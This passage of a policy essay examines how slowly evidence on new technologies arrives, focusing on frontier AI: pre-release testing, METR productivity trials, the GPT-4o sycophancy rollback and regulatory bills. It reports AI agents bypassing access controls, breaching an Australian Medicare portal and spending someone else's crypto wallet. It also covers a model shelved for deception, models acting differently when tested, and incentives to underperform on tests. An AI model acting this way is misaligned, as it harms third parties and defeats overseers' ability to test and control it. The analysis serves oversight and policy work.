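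Randomized trials that start before the rollout do best at catching up in the first sense, which is arriving while the decision is still open. Sweden had trial results before a national commitment, and England had them while telehealth was still reaching only a few thousand people. Staged rollouts come next. The Wisconsin scribe results were ready before most of the health system's clinicians had the software, but Kaiser's results came almost two years after its last hospital had started. Natural experiments come last, with results after 7 and 17 years. Monitoring is quick, but it can't be ranked with the others here because it usually answers a different question.

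The method only partly explains the long lags of natural experiments. Researchers often turn to old records because nobody planned an evaluation at the start, and by then the delay has already happened. The comparison of scribe users with non-users at five medical centers took less than three years because the record system collected the data from the first day.

Monitoring moves to the top when the methods are ranked by the second sense, whether somebody acted on the findings. The Bureau of Prisons corrected its scoring errors, and UW Health redesigned a faulty note template before its scribe trial. Both changes repaired something already in use, which DellaVigna and colleagues found was the kind of change cities were most likely to make. Staged rollouts come second, mainly because the scribe trial's favorable result agreed with what the hospital already wanted to do. Randomized trials have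 a mixed record. Their influence on English telehealth is unclear, and no decision was recorded in Dane County. Neither natural experiment in the table led to a known change.

Germany's apps complicate any ranking by study design. The companies say they almost always submit randomized trials, the design Dane County used, yet 16 of the 50 apps with a decision left the directory. German law makes removal the default when a company fails to prove a benefit, although a court can delay the removal. In Dane County, the commissioner would keep receiving the score unless somebody decided to withdraw it.

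## The evidence on frontier AI in use

More than a billion people now use AI. Researchers have run good trials of some narrow uses, such as tutoring pupils and writing doctors' notes. But frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is harder to evaluate than a sepsis alert. One person may use the same chatbot to fix a computer program and to discuss a divorce, so no single outcome, such as deaths or reading scores, captures its effects. Developers also update their models every few months, and most trials take longer than that.

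### Tests before release

AI developers test their models before releasing them, and some give outside evaluators early access. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 leading systems. Most of these tests score models on set tasks. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40 percent of them. The institute also tries to get around the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with dangerous requests, and it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

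These scores measure a model's ability, not its impact. A model that is good at finding software flaws gets the same score whether it helps a hospital's engineers fix them or helps criminals break in. The institute acknowledges that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the International AI Safety Report of 2026, the work of more than 100 experts, concluded that current tests often do not predict how models perform in the real world.

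Some tests come closer to impact evidence because they include a comparison group. In one, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure that recovers viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9) for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have. The result is a good reason for concern about misuse, though someone with a feasible protocol still has to carry it out in a laboratory.

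Outside testers say their working conditions are getting worse. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 5,000 tasks, and a tester can run 700 tasks a day. The tester has about a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once in three weeks, but only about a 34 percent chance in three days.

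Good tests are also getting more expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular security test, one that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $2 million. Easier tests soon stop being useful. David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI agents to probe clients' defenses, said those agents surpassed every public security test within four weeks. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Slater thinks evaluators are still "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

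Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. The US government's testing of frontier models is also voluntary under a June 2026 executive order. Campbell's trapped administrators protected themselves by allowing only studies whose results they could control. An AI developer can influence an evaluator without controlling the results, because the evaluator knows that a harsh report could mean less access to the next model.

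### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known randomized trial of frontier AI at work. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

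The programmers completed 246 jobs. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, but jobs took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

This trial had an advantage over earlier workplace studies, which found gains of 14 to 51 percent, because its jobs were listed before the coin flip. The earlier studies counted things like lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both counts even when no more work gets done, since it may write longer code and programmers may split one task into several.

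The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The trial used models from the first half of 2025, which are now far behind the best, and its participants were experienced programmers who knew their projects very well. The margin of error was also wide; the true increase in task time could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The more lasting finding is that the programmers misjudged their own speed. Even after the trial, they estimated that AI had made them 20 percent faster. An employer who surveyed them would have recorded a large productivity gain when their work had actually slowed. Surveys of satisfied users, such as those that hospitals and software vendors often cite, could be wrong in the same way.

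### When nobody wants to be in the comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it announced that it would change the design because the results no longer reliably showed how much AI was helping programmers. The main reason METR (2026) gives is that more programmers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

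| | First trial, early 2025 | Second trial, returning programmers | Second trial, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Margin of error | 2% longer to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The people who stayed in the trial also held back some work. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had not submitted certain jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

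Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs of equal length. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40, so it saves 26 percent overall. If the programmer submits only the first 60 to a trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10 percent. Assigning jobs by coin flip still gives a fair comparison for those 60, but the other 40 have no comparison group because nobody is willing to do them without AI. The trial will also underestimate the saving if the programmers who gain most from AI don't take part.

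METR therefore thinks the second trial probably understates the gain. It thinks AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

In earlier cases the comparison group usually disappeared because managers gave everyone the technology, as Vanderbilt did with its scribes. Here it disappeared because users refused to go without AI. Their refusal is some evidence that AI was useful to them, but it may not be reliable, because the programmers in the first trial mistakenly believed that AI was saving them time. Collingridge worried that people would come to depend on a technology before they understood its harms, and that dependence can also prevent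 them from measuring its benefits.

METR is considering several ways around the problem. It could pay programmers more to join short, intensive experiments, since people may tolerate a day without AI more easily than several months without it half the time. It could set the jobs itself, which would stop programmers from holding any back but make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would also prevent them from picking jobs, but METR expects even more would then refuse to join.

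### Chatbots and loneliness

The UK AI Security Institute reports that more than a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Its research methods include randomized trials of emotional dependence. In an early trial of this kind, published in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to it and whether they were to discuss personal matters.

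People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever group they were in. But they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply have talked to it longer. Participants were randomly assigned to different kinds of chatbot use, so the trial could compare those kinds. Because every participant had ChatGPT, it could not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Testing that would require people willing to give up their chatbots, or people who had never used one, and both groups may differ from ordinary users.

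### Limiting who gets a model

Developers can also release a model to a few people first, or not at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. This gave researchers time to look for misuse. But OpenAI had not arranged to compare people who had the model with people who didn't, so researchers could not use the delay to measure what difference GPT-2 made.

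Anthropic took a similar approach in 2026 with a far more capable model, Mythos, which could find severe flaws in every major web browser and operating system. Through Project Glasswing, it gave several organizations access to the unreleased model to secure their own systems, and promised to share what it learned. The plan was sensible because defenders could fix flaws before attackers had the same tool, but choosing who gets a model doesn't measure its effect.

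A staged release could produce evidence of impact if more organizations applied than Anthropic could serve and a lottery decided who got access first. Researchers could then compare the number of security breaches in the two groups. This comparison would understate the benefit, because fixing a flaw in a browser makes everyone who uses it safer, including the organizations still waiting. The best outcome to measure might therefore be flaws in each organization's own software. The waiting period would also have to be short, because if the model does find severe flaws, a longer wait leaves some organizations exposed.

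In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model at the time (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to appear in ChatGPT in October and to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks in alignment tests.

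This is a rare case in which a developer got a bad result while the decision was still open and gave up a product launch because of it. The case still produced no impact evidence, because nobody can observe how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public use, just as nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. OpenAI therefore cannot use this model to check whether its alignment tests predict harm in ordinary use. That would require comparing the test results of models it does release with their later behavior.

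All three decisions reduced the number of people exposed to a model, which is valuable when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. But the delay only postpones the question of the model's impact unless someone uses the time to make a comparison.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those from the old version. The users seemed to like the new version, and automated tests of its behavior also looked good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly "off", but OpenAI relied on the user data and automated tests and launched the update, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

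The updated model turned out to flatter users. It validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the training rewarded agreement. The A/B test had the same weakness, because someone who is thinking of quitting a job in anger may well prefer the version that calls the decision brave.

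The method was sound, but satisfaction was the wrong outcome to measure. Practice marks were similarly misleading in the Turkish school trial, where they rose with a chatbot while exam scores fell. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before launch, although its written guidance for models discouraged it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its monitoring had shown that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because it controls the computers that run ChatGPT and still had the previous version, whereas a school district that regrets buying laptops cannot reverse the purchase as fast.

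But monitoring showed only how the model behaved, not how it affected people. To find out whether the flattery led anyone to quit a job or stop taking medicine, researchers would have had to follow users of both versions after their conversations ended. OpenAI also realized that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Even a careful test designed around the previous year's uses could easily have missed this change.

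OpenAI promised to treat problems like flattery and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Seventeen months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is consistent with that promise. Monitoring led OpenAI, like the Bureau of Prisons, to fix its process and keep using the technology.

### Nineteen cases of misbehaving agents

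AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can do harm before anyone outside the developer uses them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during safety testing. It later set up a public page for cases in which its models acted without authorization. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

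In one case, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it continued. An AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently mark this as a problem. In another case, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 and spent money from it to complete a task. OpenAI did not discover this until September.

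The page is useful because outsiders can read what went wrong in each case. OpenAI has responded by blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and by monitoring more of their activity. But the 19 cases are only those OpenAI found and chose to publish, so they don't show how common such behavior is. If OpenAI publishes 40 cases next year, its models may have become worse, its monitoring may have improved, or it may be running more agents. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) quotes an industry analyst who welcomed the disclosures but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary".

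A breach of an Australian government website shows how long the information can take to reach the people affected. An agent inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved data that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament:

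| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| September 15 | The agency that runs Medicare confirms the weakness | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

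OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs, so the size of the search explains some of the first delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the company already had a record of the incident. The government added to the delay by not noticing the email until the following afternoon. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

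Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report such incidents quickly. That would address the 29-day delay in reporting the incident more than the 54 days it went undetected.

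Holding back a release would not have prevented this breach, because the agent was never a public product. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier to harm, since a dangerous model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to test models while developers are still training them. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but this protected people outside OpenAI only if the company also controlled what the model did internally.

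### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

The use of AI to develop better AI also happens mostly inside AI companies. Anthropic let METR examine this work at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's staff held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

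The method is close to an interrupted time series. METR used a scale that combines many tests of ability and compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the earlier trend. Its best estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since then. The result depends a good deal on the earlier trend. When METR included models from companies other than Anthropic, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

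METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it. That would be a much larger effect than METR's programmer trials could detect, but the trials timed individual jobs, while the assessment concerns a whole company's progress. Nobody has assigned AI research teams at random to work with or without AI, and a company racing its rivals would be even less willing to take part in such a trial than the programmers were.

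Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a company's best methods could intensify the race that makes careful testing so hard. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR. The consultants who reviewed the federal prison tool, by contrast, could publish the particular scoring errors they found, so anyone could see why the scores needed correcting.

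The redactions matter most for predictions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one of the assessment's central conclusions is that no observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. But METR could not publish details of the bottlenecks. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

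Outside access did produce a second opinion on the safety claims in Anthropic's August report on the risks of automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR took no payment for the assessment, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic controlled what METR could examine. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

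## What the record predicts for frontier AI

The earlier deployments support six predictions about frontier AI through the end of 2028. The percentages are rough judgments based on about a dozen technologies that somebody chose to study, and AI may be unlike any of them.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers will have test scores for new models but little impact evidence | 95% | Developers publish randomized estimates of effects on health, learning or work within six months of at least half of their major releases |
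| Rigorous results will mostly concern superseded models | 90% | Most randomized trials published in 2027 and 2028 tested a model that was still its developer's best |
| When monitoring finds a fault, developers will usually fix it and keep the product in use | 90% | Developers or regulators end more uses for good than they repair |
| Evidence will come soonest where one organization controls the rollout and holds the data | 85% | Most of the early trials follow people who adopted AI on their own |
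| A null result alone will rarely end a deployment | 85% | More than a quarter of organizations with a null result drop the tool within a year, without a scandal or budget cut |
| Average effects will be smaller than forecast and will vary widely | 75% | In most large trials with forecasts recorded in advance, the effect matches or beats the forecast |

### The cases behind the predictions

Test scores are ready on the day a model comes out, while evidence of its effects takes months or years. Schools, hospitals and courts settled for what an official could check quickly, and AI buyers have more products to check and less time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says companies and governments already base important release decisions partly on test scores. High scores can mislead them. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam,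 but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the score reveals little about its ability to practice law. The exam mostly rewards subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

Trials will continue to lag behind the models. The University of Maryland's trial of an AI tutor built on GPT-4o became public in November 2026, when that model was long out of date. An old result can still be useful if it depends more on how people behave than on the software. For example, pupils in Tennessee sent their AI tutor no messages on most practice days, and they might ignore a more capable one too.

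The Bureau of Prisons, Epic and OpenAI all repaired faulty tools and kept using or selling them. Repair is usually the easiest response because it embarrasses fewer people than withdrawal and disrupts their routines less. Null results are harder to act on because they reveal no obvious fault to fix. In the software trial that Congress ordered, nine in ten teachers wanted to keep using products with no detectable average benefit. The University of Maryland is holding back its tutor after a bad result, but it ran the trial before offering the tutor to all its students, so it had little to withdraw.

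Randomized trials of AI scribes produced results quickly because hospitals chose who got the scribes and already logged doctors' time. Control over the data also affects which questions get answered. The scribe studies didn't measure patients' health, and employers will probably learn how AI changes their output long before anyone learns how it changes their employees' skills.

The prediction about average effects is the least certain. RAND's forecast for health records and the programmers' forecast of their own speed were both far too optimistic, and results for similar tools have ranged from clear gains in Sierra Leone to losses in Türkiye. But frontier models are improving much faster than reading software or risk scores did. METR's second trial probably understated how much time AI saved, and a forecast made today about 2028 models could easily be too low.

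### What makes AI easier to study

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can run larger trials than any county court could. Detecting a half-point change in Dane County's arrest rate would have taken about 252,000 people and more than a century. The developer of a chatbot with 100 million daily users could enroll that many in a day by giving a new feature to one user in 800 and using an equal number without it as a comparison group.

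The developer also has a log of every conversation, but the log ends when the user closes the window. Outcomes such as whether a student passes the exam or a patient takes the medicine are recorded elsewhere, if at all. OpenAI's test of its flattering update included plenty of users but measured the wrong outcome. To measure learning or health, the developer would have to follow users with their consent, or work with a school or hospital that holds the records.

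Developers can also reverse a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). This would protect the option to withdraw, which Collingridge highly valued.

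A developer probably could not do the same for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for these models than for a chatbot that the developer can switch off.

### What makes AI harder to study

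By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Many had simply opened a website, whereas a school board has to vote to buy laptops. Researchers therefore have no contract date or waiting list to use for a comparison. Easy access also weakens randomized trials, because people in the control group can often use other AI tools, as they could in the trial of the lesson planner Aila, so the trial measures only the effect of adding one more tool.

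Models also change quickly. A developer that replaced its model every six months would have used 13 models during the six and a half years of the Dane County trial. One solution is to test access to whichever model is current, as UW Health did when it let the vendor update its scribe during the trial. The result then applies to a practice, such as letting doctors use an AI scribe, and may remain useful after any one version is replaced. But it's an average over several versions, so a bad one could go unnoticed.

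### Rare harms and clean records

The most serious harms from AI may also be the rarest, and a long run of safe use is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance, p, of causing a particular harm, independently of the others. Then

chance of no harm in n uses = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if a tester sees no harm in n uses, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. The last column shows what the highest rate consistent with the test would mean for a service with a billion uses a day:

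| Uses without harm | Highest plausible rate | Harms per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A developer could run three million tests, a huge number by the standards of medical trials, find no harm in any of them, and still release a model that harms 1,000 people a day.

Once the model was in service, users would match those three million tests in under five minutes. Deployment therefore reveals easily recognized harms very quickly, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It is much worse at revealing harms that also happen without AI. If 50,000 of the service's users would lose money on bad investments on an ordinary day anyway, and the chatbot's advice caused another 1,000 to lose money, the total would rise by only 2 percent, and nobody would notice the increase without a comparison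 group.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass three million of them. Criminals are another problem because, rather than using a model at random, they keep trying requests until one gets past the safeguards, and then they share it.

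Counting uses is even less helpful for a catastrophe that might happen once. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The 3/n rule is only approximate for so few launches, but the exact calculation shows that nine successes were consistent with a risk of up to 28 percent per launch.

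Researchers can still study the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The trial in which novices wrote virus-recovery protocols measured one such step. Developers can also learn from near misses, such as an agent breaking into a government website without doing much damage. This evidence can show that a barrier people were counting on no longer exists, but it can't give a reliable probability of disaster.

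### Will slow adoption leave time to learn?

Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have time to adapt. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to use the products. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two steps depend on organizations, habits and laws, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned to gain much from it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since each expansion of road testing had to be safe.

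Early figures on generative AI fit this account. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but workers used it during only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Bengio and colleagues say that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons equate asking a free chatbot one question with buying an expensive computer and working on it all day.

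Radiology also supports their side. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it has 55 percent more radiologists than it had in 2016, according to an essay in Prospect. If change is this gradual in other high-stakes work, a three-year trial may be quick enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior or outcomes, including criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety concerns and cite Epic's sepsis model as an example of how complex models can fail in ways that testing misses.

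But the sepsis model had reached hundreds of hospitals before any outsider published a validation. Virginia's courts used a simple points formula statewide for 17 years before anyone measured its effect on crime. These institutions were slow to adopt advanced methods but still took up untested tools quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the FDA's supervision of medical devices slows adoption, but Congress has exempted some of the software that advises doctors.

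These cases are more convincing evidence that people make little use of the technology they have. Two-thirds of American education software licenses went unused, doctors at UCLA used their AI scribes in three visits out of ten, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. Light use limits a technology's average effect, good or bad, so AI is less likely to change the whole economy suddenly than its test scores suggest. But light use does little to prevent rare harms, because one user among a billion may be enough to cause a disaster.

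The argument also holds only if most risks arise when people deploy AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal during the company's internal work, before customers could adopt it, so slow adoption gave no protection. Agents that can operate existing software may also need less of the product development that has slowed earlier technologies, though most organizations will still have to change how they work to benefit from them.

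Even if adoption is slow, the extra time is useful only if somebody measures something. Virginia had plenty of time.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments must also decide how much evidence to require before they regulate. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

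In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors proposed that governments adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Casper and colleagues replied that such a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. They also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to be wary of companies that ask for more evidence while declining to provide it, but it doesn't show that Bommasani and his coauthors were wrong.

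Their more useful argument relies on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Not knowing how risky an ingredient is can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but it is also a reason to require the label now.

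Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, such as registering frontier models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully met only one in February 2025, by having a government AI institute. They respond to the objection that these duties would be a burden by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. They also address the objection that information gathered under the rules could lead to stricter laws. They argue that this would happen only if lawmakers found it persuasive, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

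This plan may share a weakness with the health records program, in which hospitals collected subsidies by following detailed process rules without having to show that patients were healthier. None of the 15 goals specifically calls for a comparison group. The closest is a duty to monitor and report on a model's uses and impacts, which a company could satisfy with usage figures and a user survey. Process rules like these would probably uncover faults and dangerous incidents, but they would also have to require comparisons to measure benefits and common harms.

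The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy must help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up research. Narayanan was one of the paper's 20 authors. He and Kapoor also call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal".

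For some catastrophic risks, conclusive evidence could come only from the catastrophe, so demanding a high standard of evidence amounts to deciding not to act. A better standard would depend on how easily people could undo the harm and how easily they could undo the rule, just as the school district's choice depended on the cost of canceling. A reporting duty that expires after three years needs little evidence, while a permanent ban on a useful product needs a good deal unless the harm it prevents is also permanent.

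### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

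Requiring approval before release would give AI developers the same reason to test first that drug companies have. But a drug trial measures whether patients get better, and no trial could cover everything people do with a general-purpose model, so the regulator would have to rely mostly on tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. Approval could keep some dangerous models off the market, but it would provide little evidence about whether the approved ones help people.

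The requirement would also depend on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal, warned that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, it would have to either delay useful models or approve them after a superficial check.

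The MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to monitor AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside these companies. Independence is hard to maintain if the developer chooses and pays the monitor. A White House body called the SI Force raises the same concern by wanting frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that government assessments might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

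### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before public release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Testing before internal deployment would cover agents like the one that breached the Medicare portal, which a check at release would miss. Using government evaluators would also solve the problem that Lawrence Chan described to Axios, because their access would not depend on a company's goodwill.

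The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is the only measure in the three bills that addresses evidence lag by giving researchers more time before the next model arrives. It would have drawbacks, including delays to useful models, and regulators would need a good way to measure capabilities. If they used test scores, companies would have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests.

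Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that replaces its model every six months would release about three more models in that time.

### Making developers pay for harm

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Acemoglu and Lensman describe an incentive to adopt technology too fast, and liability would weaken it because companies would pay for more of the damage. It would also let developers decide how to prevent harm, since they know more about their models than any regulator does.

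But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million and has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the developer should not go ahead. But if the developer has only $5 billion, its expected payout is at most $50 million, and the release still looks profitable. German insurers had this problem on a small scale when the maker of a migraine app became insolvent owing them money. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms that are easy to trace, such as a break-in by an AI agent, and poorly for catastrophes and for slow harms that can't be traced to one company, such as a decline in pupils' learning.

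Liability can even discourage a company from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues cite common legal advice to avoid putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to test models and record the results. The SAFE AI Act would combine transparency and incident reporting with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

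### Sharing data and paying for trials

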